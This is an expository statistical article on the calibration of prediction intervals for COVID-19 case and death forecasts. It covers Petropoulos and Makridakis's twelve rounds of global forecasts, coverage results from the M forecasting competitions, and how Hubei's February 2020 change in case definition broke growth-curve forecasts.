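For day one, the computer draws a random innovation, say +2%. The total becomes 100,000 × 1.05 × 1.02, or 107,100. The growth factor rises by half the innovation, 1%, from 1.05 to 1.0605. For day two, the computer draws −1%. The total becomes 107,100 × 1.0605 × 0.99, or about 112,400, and the growth factor falls to about 1.055. The computer continues to day ten, records the total and starts again from 100,000.

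The forecasting function in the programming language R, which Petropoulos and colleagues used, draws 5,000 of these paths by default, according to *Forecasting with ETS models*. When the 5,000 totals are sorted from lowest to highest, the 90% interval runs from about the 250th to the 4,750th, and the 50% interval from about the 1,250th to the 3,750th.

In this example the point forecast is about 163,000 and the 90% interval runs from roughly 112,000 to 235,000. The interval extends further above the point forecast (72,000) than below it (51,000) because high innovations raise the growth rate and the extra growth applies to a larger total, whereas the reductions from low innovations apply to a smaller one.

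With a standard deviation of 5% instead of 2%, the interval would run from about 63,000 to 397,000. The lower limit would be far below the 100,000 cases that officials have already reported, because a multiplicative model keeps the total above zero but still allows it to fall.

Petropoulos and Makridakis call their point forecast the "mean estimate", but the R function calculates it by setting every future innovation to zero. This gives a value closer to the median, which is lower than the mean when the distribution has a long upper tail.

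The simulated paths also all use one set of parameters, as though the forecaster knew them exactly. *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* describes how to vary the parameters from path to path, and how to draw innovations from the model's past errors instead of a normal distribution. Petropoulos and colleagues assumed normal errors and do not mention varying the parameters, so their intervals apparently left out the uncertainty in the parameter estimates. In the first round, they had ten observations to estimate two smoothing parameters, a starting level, a starting trend and the size of the innovations. Their intervals were still wide because the innovations compounded.

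### Twelve rounds of forecasts

The first forecast used data from 22 to 31 January 2020 and covered 1 to 10 February. Every ten days the forecasters added the new data, re-estimated the parameters and forecast the next ten days. The twelfth round ended on 30 May. The global counts came from Johns Hopkins University.

The first four rounds for confirmed cases went as follows. The forecast and outcome for 20 February are calculated from the error that Petropoulos and Makridakis report. Percentages are relative to the outcome.

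| Target date | Point forecast | Upper limit of 90% interval | Outcome | Error (outcome minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 209,000 | 534,000 | 43,000 | −388% |
| 20 February | 81,000 | 1.2 million | 75,000 | −7.7% |
| 1 March | 83,000 | 600,000 | 88,000 | +6.2% |
| 11 March | 112,000 | 613,000 | 127,000 | +12.1% |

The forecast for 20 February came close even though China widened its definition of a case on 13 February. The error in the forecast for 1 March was 6.2% of all cases but about 40% of the new ones.

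The upper limits were very high. On 20 February the world had about 75,000 confirmed cases, and the upper limit of the 90% interval for 1 March was 525,000 higher. The count rose by about 13,000. Petropoulos and Makridakis do not give the lower limit, but it was probably far below 75,000. If it was below the forecast by the same factor as the upper limit was above it, it would have been about 11,500.

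The forecast for 21 March was 210,000 cases, with a 25% chance of more than 413,000 and a 5% chance of more than 1.19 million. Petropoulos and colleagues later noted that cases had grown at least 2.4-fold in three of the first eleven rounds. This round was almost certainly one of the three, which would put the outcome at 300,000 or more. The forecast was therefore far too low, but the outcome was inside the 50% interval.

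Forecast errors for cases were below 10% from 22 to 31 March, rose above that in the first 20 days of April as lockdowns slowed the spread, and stayed below 3% from then on. Over all rounds, the five-day-ahead forecasts had an average error of 9.4% for cases and 7.6% for deaths.

Petropoulos and colleagues also compared their point forecasts of US deaths with those of a rival team. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic*, describe that team's forecasts as statistical extrapolations that assume the recent trend is informative. Exponential smoothing had an average error of 4.4% one step ahead and 16.3% four steps ahead, compared with 4.9% and 14.0% for the rival team over nearly the same weeks. The point forecasts were competitive, but average errors don't show whether either team's intervals were the right width.

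Petropoulos and colleagues calculated the first seven rounds of death forecasts retrospectively and began publishing live ones in mid-April, so the forecasts of cases are the better test.

### A limit on the smoothing parameters

After seven rounds, Petropoulos and colleagues stopped the software from choosing very low smoothing parameters for cases, because they had noticed low values could make the intervals too narrow. They applied the same limit to every round of the deaths forecasts, including the seven they calculated afterwards.

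They were right about how the model behaves. If β is close to zero, the simulated growth rate hardly changes from day to day, and the interval doesn't allow for the epidemic speeding up or slowing down. In the earlier example, with innovations of 2%, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower the upper limit of the 90% interval from about 235,000 to 190,000.

However, their own results gave them little reason for the change. Six of seven outcomes had by then fallen inside the 50% intervals, so the intervals already looked wide. *Pure Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models* raises the opposite concern about short series: parameter estimates from limited data are often unnecessarily large, which makes forecasts overreact to the latest figures. In its tests, shrinking the parameters towards zero improved both the forecasts and the prediction intervals.

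The width also depended on how the forecasters grouped the data. For 21 March, Petropoulos and Makridakis also forecast mainland China and the rest of the world separately and added the results. The point forecast fell only from 210,000 to 207,000, but the uncertainty was considerably lower. They suggest that this was because cases outside China had only recently taken off. Different groupings of the data can evidently produce nearly the same forecast but quite different intervals, so a reader who sees only one interval cannot tell how much of its width comes from the epidemic rather than from the grouping.

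### What twelve forecasts can show

Both cases and deaths fell well inside their 50% intervals in every round except the first, when they fell inside the 90% intervals. If the 50% intervals had been well calibrated, hits should have been as likely as heads in 12 coin tosses. The chance of 11 or more heads is 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3%.

Treating the 12 case forecasts and 12 death forecasts as 24 separate tests would exaggerate the evidence. Their errors had the same sign in 11 of the 12 rounds, so when one forecast did well, the other usually did too.

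The rounds may not be independent either. The forecasts of cases were too high in the first two rounds, too low in the next three and too high in the last seven, so changes in the epidemic's direction evidently lasted longer than ten days. If the model were right, the innovations in one round would be unrelated to those in the next, because the ten-day periods do not overlap. If the 12 rounds contain only three or four separate episodes, such as the decline in China, the spread to Europe and the lockdowns, then 11 hits are less surprising than they are under the coin-toss calculation.

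The small errors are further evidence that the intervals were too wide, at least by the end. On 20 May the world had 5 million confirmed cases, and the forecasters gave a 5% chance of more than 15 million by 30 May. The total that day was around 6 million, and the point forecast was within 3% of it. If the errors were roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, an upper limit of 15 million implies a typical error of a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. An error below 3% would then happen only about 4% of the time.

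On the same assumption about the errors, if intervals labelled 50% really cover 11 outcomes in 12, they are about 2.6 times too wide overall on a logarithmic scale. That estimate is very rough. If the true coverage were 66%, at least 11 hits in 12 would still happen about 5% of the time, and the intervals would be only 1.4 times too wide.

The 90% intervals contained all 12 outcomes, which is unremarkable. Perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would do so 28% of the time, and perfectly calibrated 95% intervals 54% of the time. Containing all 12 outcomes also doesn't rule out serious overconfidence. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contained only 78% of outcomes in the long run, they would still have about a 5% chance of containing all 12. Showing that the true coverage is at least 90%, by the same 5% standard, would take 29 consecutive outcomes inside the intervals, or more than nine months of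 non-overlapping ten-day forecasts of a single series.

With so few forecasts, the 50% intervals are more useful to check than wider ones. They should miss about half the time, so a dozen rounds are enough to show that they are too wide. They reveal little about extremes, though. A model can produce intervals that are too wide on ordinary days and still underestimate rare jumps, as happened with recoveries in Pakistan.

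### The case for wide intervals

Petropoulos and colleagues concede that the calibration of their forecasts was "not ideal", but argue that wide intervals are acceptable when an outcome is hard to predict. In a blog post written during the exercise, Petropoulos, Makridakis and Stylianou say that a government loses more by underestimating a pandemic than by preparing for cases that never come, so they would rather identify extreme scenarios than miss them. They add in their paper that several models used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention understated the uncertainty in April 2020.

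The asymmetry is a reason to prepare for an unlikely outcome, not to overstate its probability. A health ministry that fears a shortage of beds can plan for the upper limit of a calibrated 90% interval, or of a 98% interval if it is especially cautious. If the forecasters have already widened the interval by an unknown amount, the ministry will unknowingly add its own caution to theirs. At most, the asymmetry justifies raising the upper limit. Widening the interval in both directions also makes very low outcomes look more likely, which could encourage a government to do too little.

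The forecasters defended the limit of 15 million by pointing out that cases had more than doubled in ten days in three earlier rounds. That argument was reasonable in March, but by late May growth had slowed a great deal, and for the previous round they had expected an increase of only 24%. Reaching 15 million would have taken a million new cases a day, about ten times the number countries were then reporting. A planner who relied on that limit would have had to prepare for ten times as many new cases as arrived, but without it would have had no upper limit for the 90% interval.

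The interval score, where lower is better, adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the outcome. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 points for every case by which the outcome falls outside. The published interval was at least 9 million cases wide, since it ran from below the point forecast to 15 million. An interval from 5 to 7 million would have scored 2 million, and it would have beaten the published one unless the total had passed about 7.35 million. In the first round, the wide interval did better, because a much narrower one around 209,000 would have been far from the outcome of 43,000.

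Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest reading the forecasts as projections of what would happen if nothing changed. If a forecast alarms a government into acting, the response may reduce cases and leave the forecast too high. They think measures such as China's travel restrictions and new hospitals help explain the error in the first round. This defence is fair for the point forecasts but less convincing for the intervals, because the forecasters attached probabilities to the number of cases that would actually be reported worldwide, without assuming that there would be no new restrictions.

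Petropoulos and Makridakis also write that large and consistent errors, perhaps outside the prediction interval, should be taken as a sign that the pattern has changed and that governments may need to act. Wide intervals make such changes hard to detect. Between 2 and 21 March 2020, the epidemic began to spread rapidly in Europe and the United States, and cases exceeded the point forecast in both rounds. Both totals were still inside the 50% interval, so anyone waiting for a total outside the range would have had no warning.

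## The forecasting competitions: how often nominal 95% intervals contain the outcome

Twelve ten-day rounds are too few to measure coverage precisely. Statisticians have tested ARIMA and exponential smoothing on thousands of business and economic series, and the nominal 95% intervals have usually contained between 70% and 90% of outcomes.

Most of these tests use data from the M competitions, named after Spyros Makridakis, one of the forecasters of global COVID-19 cases. The first competition, in 1982, had 1,001 time series, and the third (M3), in 2000, had 3,003. *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* (Ellis, 2016) shows two of the 1982 series, Canadian copper ore production and the ratio of civilian employment to the working-age population.

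The organisers withheld the last 6 observations of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. Anyone can fit a model to the remaining data, calculate intervals and count how many of the withheld observations fall inside them. Each series has only one forecast origin, but there are thousands of series.

### Coverage on withheld data

Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues checked intervals for all 1,001 series of the first competition in *Confidence Intervals* (1987). The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the nominal share in the data used for fitting, but much higher in the withheld data for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

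Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, used exponential smoothing with a trend that gradually flattens. The nominal 95% intervals contained 78% of outcomes.

In *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (2000; journal version 2002), Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues applied automatically chosen exponential smoothing models to the M and M3 data. According to Hyndman's summary on R-bloggers, *Prediction intervals too narrow*, coverage of nominal 95% intervals on the withheld data ranged from 71% to 87%.

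Ellis repeated the exercise on M3 with newer software in freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016) and found better coverage, 90% for exponential smoothing and 88% for ARIMA. Those averages count every outcome equally, and about 69% of the M3 outcomes come from monthly series, which tend to have the best coverage.

If errors are roughly normal, coverage can be converted into width. When the true standard deviation is k times the stated one, a 95% interval covers

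$$2\,\Phi(1.96/k) - 1$$

of outcomes, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 81% if k is 1.5 and 67% if k is 2. Working backwards from the observed coverage gives the factor by which the intervals should have been wider:

| Test | Data | Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lusk and Belhadjali, cited by Gardner | 111 M series | ARMA | about 80% | 1.5 |
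| Gardner | 1,001 M series | Exponential smoothing | 78% | 1.6 |
| Hyndman and colleagues | M and M3 | Exponential smoothing | 71% to 87% | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| freerangestats.info | 3,003 M3 series | Exponential smoothing | 90% | 1.2 |
| freerangestats.info | 3,003 M3 series | ARIMA | 88% | 1.3 |

However, widening every interval by the same factor doesn't correct them all. In Ellis's M3 test, the 80% intervals contained 75% of outcomes for exponential smoothing and 74% for ARIMA, so they needed to be only 11% and 14% wider, while the 95% intervals needed to be 19% and 26% wider. Very large errors are evidently more common than they would be under a normal distribution, which supports Chatfield's preference for publishing 80% or 90% intervals.

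Misses also cluster in particular series. Ellis found a few series in which the interval contained none of the outcomes, because the forecast "went wrong and stayed wrong". Average coverage of 90% can therefore combine many series whose intervals nearly always contain the outcome with a few whose intervals never do.

### Horizon, frequency and length

Coverage fell quickly over the first few periods in Gardner's test:

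| Periods ahead | Coverage of 95% intervals | Series still in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | Yearly, quarterly and monthly |
| 3 | 82% | Yearly, quarterly and monthly |
| 6 | 72% | Yearly, quarterly and monthly |
| 7 | 77% | Quarterly and monthly |
| 9 | 77% | Monthly |
| 18 | 74% | Monthly |

The rise after period six probably occurs because the yearly series drop out. Coverage of the monthly series declines only slightly between 9 and 18 months ahead.

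Gardner measured the model's errors on the fitted data separately at one period ahead, two periods ahead and so on, and used these errors instead of a formula to widen the intervals with the horizon. The intervals were still too narrow, because errors after the forecast origin were larger than errors at the same horizon before it.

In a subset of 111 series, coverage was 63% for yearly data, 72% for quarterly and 80% for monthly. Part of this difference comes from length, since the yearly series had an average of only 20 observations for fitting. Coverage was 57% for series with fewer than 20 observations and 80% for the six series with 20 to 29. It was no higher than 80% for series with more than 60. More data evidently stops helping quite early, so most of the remaining shortfall from 95% must have another cause.

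Ellis found the opposite pattern in M3, where coverage was better in series with longer forecast periods. He suggests that random variation, which the intervals include, eventually outweighs the error from having the wrong model. But the longest forecasts in M3 are all for monthly series and the shortest are all for yearly ones, so his comparison can't separate the effect of horizon from that of frequency.

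The newest comparable test is by Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*. They compared a new Bayesian method with standard software on M3. They report how many outcomes fell below the 5th and 95th percentiles of each forecast, and subtracting one from the other gives the coverage of a 90% interval:

| M3 series | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | Bayesian smoothing |
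|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 79% | 73% | 85% |
| Quarterly | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Monthly | 87% | 86% | 87% |
| Other | 88% | 90% | 93% |
| All | 85% | 83% | 86% |

About 5% of outcomes fell below the lower limit of the exponential smoothing intervals, as they should, but 9% fell above the upper limit. For a growing series, this means the model too often underestimated how much the series could grow.

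### Four sources of uncertainty

The standard formulas for prediction intervals account only for the random errors, or innovations. Hyndman's summary lists three other sources of uncertainty: the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the past data will continue.

The formulas tend to underestimate even the size of the innovations, because software estimates σ from the model's errors on the data used to fit it. Chatfield describes neural networks fitted to a well-known airline data set. The standard deviation of their one-step errors was about twice as large on new data as on the fitted data. The ratio was larger for more complicated networks, which fitted better but forecast worse.

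Parameter uncertainty has a simple formula in one special case, a random walk with drift. Applied to a cumulative count, this model describes an epidemic in which daily counts vary independently around a fixed average. The forecaster must estimate that average from n past days, and the variance of the h-day error is

$$\text{Var} = h\sigma^2 + \frac{h^2\sigma^2}{n} = h\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{h}{n}\right)$$

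The first term comes from the h future innovations. The second comes from the error in the estimated average, which shifts every forecast day in the same direction, so this term grows with the square of the horizon. With 120 days of data, as in Pakistan, allowing for this error widens a ten-day interval by 4%. With 20 days of data it widens the interval by 22%, and a nominal 95% interval that ignores the error covers about 89% of outcomes. Most other models have no exact formula.

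Choosing the wrong model can lower coverage more than having to estimate the coefficients does. In a simulation on freerangestats.info, Ellis generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA(1,1,1) model with both coefficients set to 0.5. He fitted models to the first 90 observations and forecast the last ten. When he specified the correct form and the software estimated only the coefficients, the 80% and 95% intervals covered just under 80% and 95% of outcomes. When the software also selected p, d and q, coverage was noticeably lower, and the gap grew with the horizon.

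Ellis suspects that the main problem was choosing the wrong number of differences, d. A calculation with his coefficients shows how this could make intervals too narrow. Suppose the software skips the differencing and treats the series as stationary, with each deviation from a fixed level shrinking by 10% per period. Its one-step interval would have the right width, but its ten-step interval would be only 68% as wide as it should be, because old shocks fade in the model but not in the actual series. Even if its point forecasts were as good as the correct model's, a 95% interval would cover 95% of outcomes one step ahead, 90% five steps ahead and 82% ten steps ahead.

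In Chatfield's real example of the same choice, two models fitted a series about equally well, but the one with differencing gave much wider intervals than the stationary one. The wider intervals were more realistic because the series had risen sharply near the end and could plausibly move a long way again.

He also describes a study by the statistician David Draper, who compared ten economic models for forecasting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models often disagreed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future within the chosen model. The rest came from not knowing which model, or which assumptions about the future, to use. An interval that accounts for only 20% of the variance is 45% as wide as it should be, so a nominal 95% interval covers about 62% of outcomes.

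One process generated all 100 observations in Ellis's simulated series, so the series could not change course the way Hubei's case count did in February 2020. In a quarterly series that Gardner gives as an example, the trend changed sharply after the forecast origin, and only three of the eight outcomes fell inside the normal 95% intervals.

### What the remedies regained

Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, tested two corrections for parameter uncertainty. One adds an estimate of the error in the smoothing parameters to the forecast variance. The other is a Bayesian simulation that makes 1,000 draws of σ and the smoothing parameters from the range that the data support, and simulates future paths with each draw.

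They generated the data from a seasonal version of Holt's method and fitted that same method, so the model was always right. The table gives the average results for quarterly data, with each figure showing coverage as a percentage of its nominal level:

| Observations | Standard formula | Adjusted variance | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| 36 | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| 72 | 92 | 95 | 95 |

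Averaged over the three series lengths, 95% intervals contained the outcome about 76% of the time with the standard formula, 85% with the adjusted variance and 86% with the Bayesian simulation. The corrections help most with very short series. With 72 observations they add only about three percentage points, which fits Chatfield's view that parameter error is usually minor beyond about 50 observations. A seasonal model has more parameters than the models in the earlier sections, so a simple ARIMA(0,2,1) model would probably lose less coverage.

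In Ellis's M3 test, bootstrapping reduced the coverage of 95% intervals from 90% to 88% for exponential smoothing and from 88% to 86% for ARIMA. Bootstrapping simulates future errors by drawing from the model's past errors. This can correct the shape of the error distribution, but if the fitted errors are too small, the simulated ones will be too. Chatfield cites a study in which bootstrapped intervals were "far too narrow" for growth curves, the S-shaped curves that forecasters often fit to epidemic totals.

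The Bayesian method of Smyl and colleagues includes parameter uncertainty, lets extreme errors occur more often than under a normal distribution, and lets the size of the errors grow with the level of the series. Its trend can grow faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential, which would suit many epidemics. Yet across M3, its 90% intervals contained the outcome only half a percentage point more often than those from ordinary exponential smoothing, and in the quarterly series they contained it less often.

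The interval score shows a bigger improvement because it also counts width and the size of each miss. The new method's average score was 11% lower than that of exponential smoothing for 90% intervals and 21% lower for 98% intervals. Most of the gain at 98% came from letting the errors grow with the level. Without this, the score rose from 15.9 to 19.8, close to the 20.1 of exponential smoothing. Going back to normally distributed errors raised it only from 15.9 to 16.1. The deaths forecast for Pakistan used one error variance throughout, like the version that scored 19.8.

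Combining models allows for uncertainty about which one is right. Averaging two intervals that are both too narrow won't help much, so Ellis took the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits from exponential smoothing and ARIMA. The combined 95% intervals covered 94% of M3 outcomes, and the 80% intervals covered 83%. In his later tests on three collections, the combined intervals were still too narrow for non-seasonal data, and the 80% intervals were too wide for monthly data. The combined interval is also useless if a bad model produces an absurdly wide one.

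More elaborate combinations choose and weight the models to suit each series. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) does this using features of the series, and its intervals outperformed a wide range of benchmarks on data from the fourth competition, M4.

Combining intervals helps only when the models disagree. For deaths in Pakistan, exponential smoothing and ARIMA were almost the same model, so taking the widest range across the two would hardly have widened the published interval. A forecaster would need a model with different assumptions, such as one for the logarithm of daily deaths or one that uses earlier case counts.

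Gardner's remedy was to widen the intervals using Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, at most 1/k² of the probability lies more than k standard deviations from the mean. To guarantee 95% coverage, k must be 4.47 instead of 1.96, which makes the interval 2.3 times as wide. These intervals covered 96% of outcomes across the 1,001 series, but only 83% in the yearly series of the smaller sample.

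The inequality would normally give far more than 95% coverage. It came close to the target here because the extra width happened to offset the larger errors after the forecast origin, and Gardner acknowledges that this might not happen with other data. Intervals widened this much would have contained all three outcomes in Pakistan, but the interval for cases would have run from about 12,000 to 65,000 new cases in ten days. Chatfield objects that intervals like these can be too wide to be much use in practice.

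### From business series to epidemic totals

Borrowing a widening factor from the competitions would be risky. Of the two intervals that failed in Pakistan, the one for deaths needed to be 1.31 times as wide to contain the outcome, and the one for recoveries 1.73 times as wide. The M3 factor for ARIMA, 1.26, would have been too small for both, and Gardner's factor of about 1.6 would have been enough only for deaths.

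Coverage was generally best for monthly series and worst for yearly series. It probably depends on how much the process can change before the target date rather than how often it is recorded, so daily series would not necessarily do better than monthly ones. Global COVID-19 cases sometimes more than doubled in ten days, which copper production would be very unlikely to do in 18 months. In this respect, ten days of a new epidemic may be more like several years of a business series, and coverage may be closer to that of the yearly series.

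Differencing mistakes also matter more for cumulative counts. Suppose a forecaster differences Pakistan's deaths once instead of twice, and so treats daily deaths as varying independently around a fixed average. With one-day errors of the same size, the ten-day interval would be about a third as wide. If the twice-differenced model were right, this narrower 95% interval would cover only about 47% of outcomes.

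Some intervals are wide enough, even in the competitions' own field. Ellis found that exponential smoothing intervals for monthly and quarterly tourism data covered at least as many outcomes as they should. The global COVID-19 intervals were too wide, but they came from a multiplicative model that software usually leaves out, so the competition results are a better guide to the additive models used in Pakistan.

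Mortality data are closer to epidemic counts than business series are. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* tests nominal 95% intervals on data for 23 countries from 2016 to 2018. Intervals based on the negative binomial distribution, which suits highly variable counts, covered 93% of outcomes over the whole year. But they covered 99% from September to November and only 85% from December to February, when influenza can make deaths harder to predict.

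## Hubei, February 2020: when the series changes after the forecast is made

By 9 February 2020, the Chinese province of Hubei had reported 27,100 confirmed cases of COVID-19. In *Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China*, Roosa, Lee and colleagues (2020) forecast a total of about 37,000 for 19 February. The official total that day was 61,682. Between those dates, China began counting patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive laboratory test.

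### Three curves with a ceiling

The forecasts came from three growth curves, which describe the shape of an epidemic without modelling how people infect one another. One was the generalised logistic model:

$$C'(t) = r\,C(t)^p\left(1 - \frac{C(t)}{K}\right)$$

C is the cumulative count and C′ the number of new cases a day. The growth rate is r, and p sets how close early growth is to exponential, with p = 1 for fully exponential growth. K is the final size of the epidemic. As C approaches K, the bracketed term shrinks to zero and the cumulative curve flattens. The Richards model changes the bracketed term slightly, so the slowdown need not mirror the rise. The sub-epidemic model adds up overlapping logistic curves, each starting when the one before it passes a threshold, so it can follow an epidemic with several peaks.

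Roosa and colleagues fitted each curve to Hubei's 19 daily totals since 22 January. They then generated 200 artificial data sets by adding random noise to the fitted curve, refitted the model to each, and ran 30 simulations from every refitted curve. The resulting 6,000 paths gave the 95% prediction interval. Unlike the ARIMA intervals for Pakistan, these intervals allow for uncertainty about the parameters.

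The assumed noise was too small, however. It had a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the variance of Hubei's total could not exceed about 27,100. The mean squared error of the fitted curves was about 69,000, at least 2.5 times as large. Errors in a cumulative curve also carry over from one day to the next, which makes intervals of this kind narrower still.

The estimates of K were a warning. These are the ones from the generalised logistic model as each day's data arrived:

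| Data up to | Estimated final size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 68,730 | 48,730 to 104,110 |
| 6 February | 67,484 | 52,358 to 91,421 |
| 7 February | 41,700 | 39,001 to 44,606 |
| 8 February | 40,253 | 38,528 to 42,232 |
| 9 February | 38,134 | 37,198 to 39,251 |

The intervals for 6 and 7 February do not overlap, although the second uses only one more day of data. If the intervals had been realistic, one day would rarely have moved the estimate that far. Roosa and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the forecasts had been stable over the last three days and concluded that the epidemic had reached saturation, but the estimated final size was still falling.

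### The forecasts against the official totals

The outcomes come mainly from the World Health Organization's daily *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020). Its dates match the forecasters' dates, since both sources give 27,100 cases for Hubei on 9 February. The forecasts in the table are the lowest and highest of the three models' average forecasts, so they are not prediction intervals.

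| Target date | Hubei: forecasts | Hubei: outcome | Other provinces: forecasts | Other provinces: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 34,509 to 34,596 | 51,986 | 11,317 to 12,118 | 11,946 |
| 19 February | 36,854 to 37,230 | 61,682 | 11,549 to 13,069 | 12,598 |
| 24 February | 37,415 to 38,028 | about 64,300 | 11,588 to 13,499 | about 13,000 |

The last row is approximate. WHO gives 64,084 cases for Hubei on 23 February. Over the next day, all of mainland China added 409 cases, and Hubei removed 195 it had counted twice, according to the National Health Commission's *Feb 24* (2020) briefing.

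All the Hubei intervals for 19 and 24 February must have missed these totals. The paper shows the limits of its prediction intervals only in charts, but its estimates of K give a rough upper bound. The highest upper limit for K in the two single-curve models was 40,128, and Poisson noise would add only a few hundred cases, so those intervals reached about 40,500 at most. This is more than 21,000 below the outcome on 19 February. The sub-epidemic model's intervals were about as wide. Hubei reported about 34,600 new cases over the ten days, roughly three and a half times as many as forecast.

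The new definition applied only to Hubei, so the other provinces serve as a comparison. There the outcome fell between the lowest and highest average forecasts at all three horizons. The same forecasters, using the same models from the same origin, had no comparable failure where the definition stayed the same, though this doesn't establish that the 95% intervals were calibrated.

The count of 51,986 cases for 14 February included 36,602 laboratory-confirmed cases and 15,384 that doctors had diagnosed clinically. The forecasts were about 17,400 too low, and the clinically diagnosed cases, a category added by the change in definition, account for 88% of that. The other 2,000 or so cases were an ordinary forecast error, though a large one. Laboratory-confirmed cases had risen by 9,502 in five days, 27% more than the highest average forecast of the increase.

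According to WHO, the laboratory-confirmed total reached 37,884 on 15 February, already more than the average forecasts for 19 February. WHO counted another 955 laboratory-confirmed cases the next day, which took the total past the average forecasts for 24 February, eight days early.

By 19 February WHO was publishing only the combined figure, so the laboratory-confirmed total has to be estimated from then on. New laboratory-confirmed cases fell by about a quarter a day between 14 and 16 February, from 1,728 to 955. If they had kept falling at that rate, the total would have been about 40,500 on 19 February and 41,400 on 24 February. The intervals would probably have missed even under the old definition, but by hundreds or a few thousand cases instead of more than 20,000. This estimate is rough, because the new rules may have changed whom doctors sent for testing, and some patients diagnosed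 clinically might have tested positive later.

The case definition changed while *Real-time forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic in China* (2020) was in press. Roosa and colleagues submitted the paper on 10 February, the journal accepted it on 12 February, and it appeared online on 14 February. The published version adds a note that any assessment of the forecasts would need to account for the new definition. That is fair when judging how well the growth curves described the epidemic, but a hospital planner or journalist who used the interval as a range for the official total would still have been wrong.

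The same change made one global forecast look better. Petropoulos and Makridakis's forecast for 20 February was about 8% too high. At least 17,400 of the roughly 75,000 cases worldwide were clinically diagnosed cases from Hubei, and without them the forecast would have been about 40% too high. Their prediction interval was so wide that it would have contained either total.

### What a break does to coverage

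A stochastic trend and a structural break can both move a series away from its forecast. An ARIMA(0,2,1) model estimates from past data how much the daily count drifts and widens the prediction interval to match, but the interval does not account for a structural break that happens after the forecast is made.

Suppose the daily count rises by δ on the first day after the forecast origin and stays higher. Each of the h days adds δ to the total, so the forecast is too low by

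$$h\delta$$

Now suppose the slope changes instead, so that the daily count is δ higher than forecast on day one, 2δ higher on day two and so on. The error in the total is

$$\delta(1 + 2 + \dots + h) = \frac{\delta h(h+1)}{2}$$

Over ten days, these come to 10δ and 55δ. If the break occurs partway through, h is the number of forecast days it affects. A one-off batch of cases adds the same amount to the total whatever the horizon.

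Hubei's new case definition added most of its extra cases in one batch. WHO reported 13,332 clinically diagnosed cases on 13 February and asked China when in the outbreak they had occurred. The next three daily counts were 3,095, 1,138 and 888. The official totals imply that Hubei also removed about 1,000 cases from the first batch. On 20 February China stopped adding clinically diagnosed cases in Hubei, according to WDG Public Health (2020), a local health agency in Canada. This caused a second break in the daily count, in the opposite direction, between the ten-day and fifteen-day forecast targets.

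The effect on coverage depends on the size of the bias compared with σₕ, the standard deviation of the forecast error. If the bias is b standard deviations and errors are otherwise normal, a 95% interval covers

$$\Phi(1.96 - b) - \Phi(-1.96 - b)$$

of outcomes, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Bias, in forecast standard deviations | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
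| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 15% |

A small break in the series lowers coverage only slightly, but coverage falls quickly as the break gets larger. With a bias of two standard deviations, an interval would have to be 1.86 times as wide to cover 95% of outcomes, assuming the forecaster doesn't know the direction of the bias and widens both sides equally.

The deaths forecast for Pakistan, for example, implied 114 deaths a day, and its ten-day error had a standard deviation of about 129. If daily deaths changed by 13 from the first day onwards, the ten-day total would shift by 130, enough to lower coverage to 83%. A change that began at 2.3 deaths a day and grew by 2.3 each day would have about the same effect.

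A model with a stochastic trend has some protection against a lasting shift, because its interval already allows the level to move. If a forecaster instead treats daily counts as varying independently around a fixed average, with standard deviation s, the error in the h-day total has standard deviation s√h. A lasting shift of s in the daily count then biases the total by √h standard deviations, so coverage would be 83% one day ahead but only about 11% ten days ahead. In the Pakistani deaths model, a lasting shift of one innovation standard deviation produces a bias that stays close to one forecast standard deviation from day one to day ten, so coverage hardly changes with the horizon.

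Lockdowns and new waves have the same effect. If a lockdown makes the daily count fall by an extra 20 cases each day, starting on the first day of a ten-day forecast, the final total will be 1,100 below the forecast. If its effect starts only on day six, the total will be 300 below. A new wave that raises the daily count at the same rate will put the total above the forecast by the same amounts. A forecaster who knows that a lockdown has begun could adjust for it, but a model fitted only to past counts does not include that information. The Hubei forecasts assumed that existing control measures would continue, and they did.

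### After the jump

Once a jump is in the data, a model can project it forward as if the epidemic had changed. With the θ of the Pakistani deaths model, 42% of each innovation stays in the daily count. Applied to Hubei on 13 February, such a model would have added about 5,600 cases a day to the forecast because of the 13,332 clinically diagnosed cases, or 56,000 over ten days. The province's total rose by only about 16,000 in that time.

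One remedy is to correct the data before refitting the model. *Forecasting the long-term trend of COVID-19 epidemic using a dynamic model* did this by redistributing the clinically confirmed cases of 12 to 14 February. For Hubei outside Wuhan, the new forecast of 18,844 cases was within 6% of the outcome.

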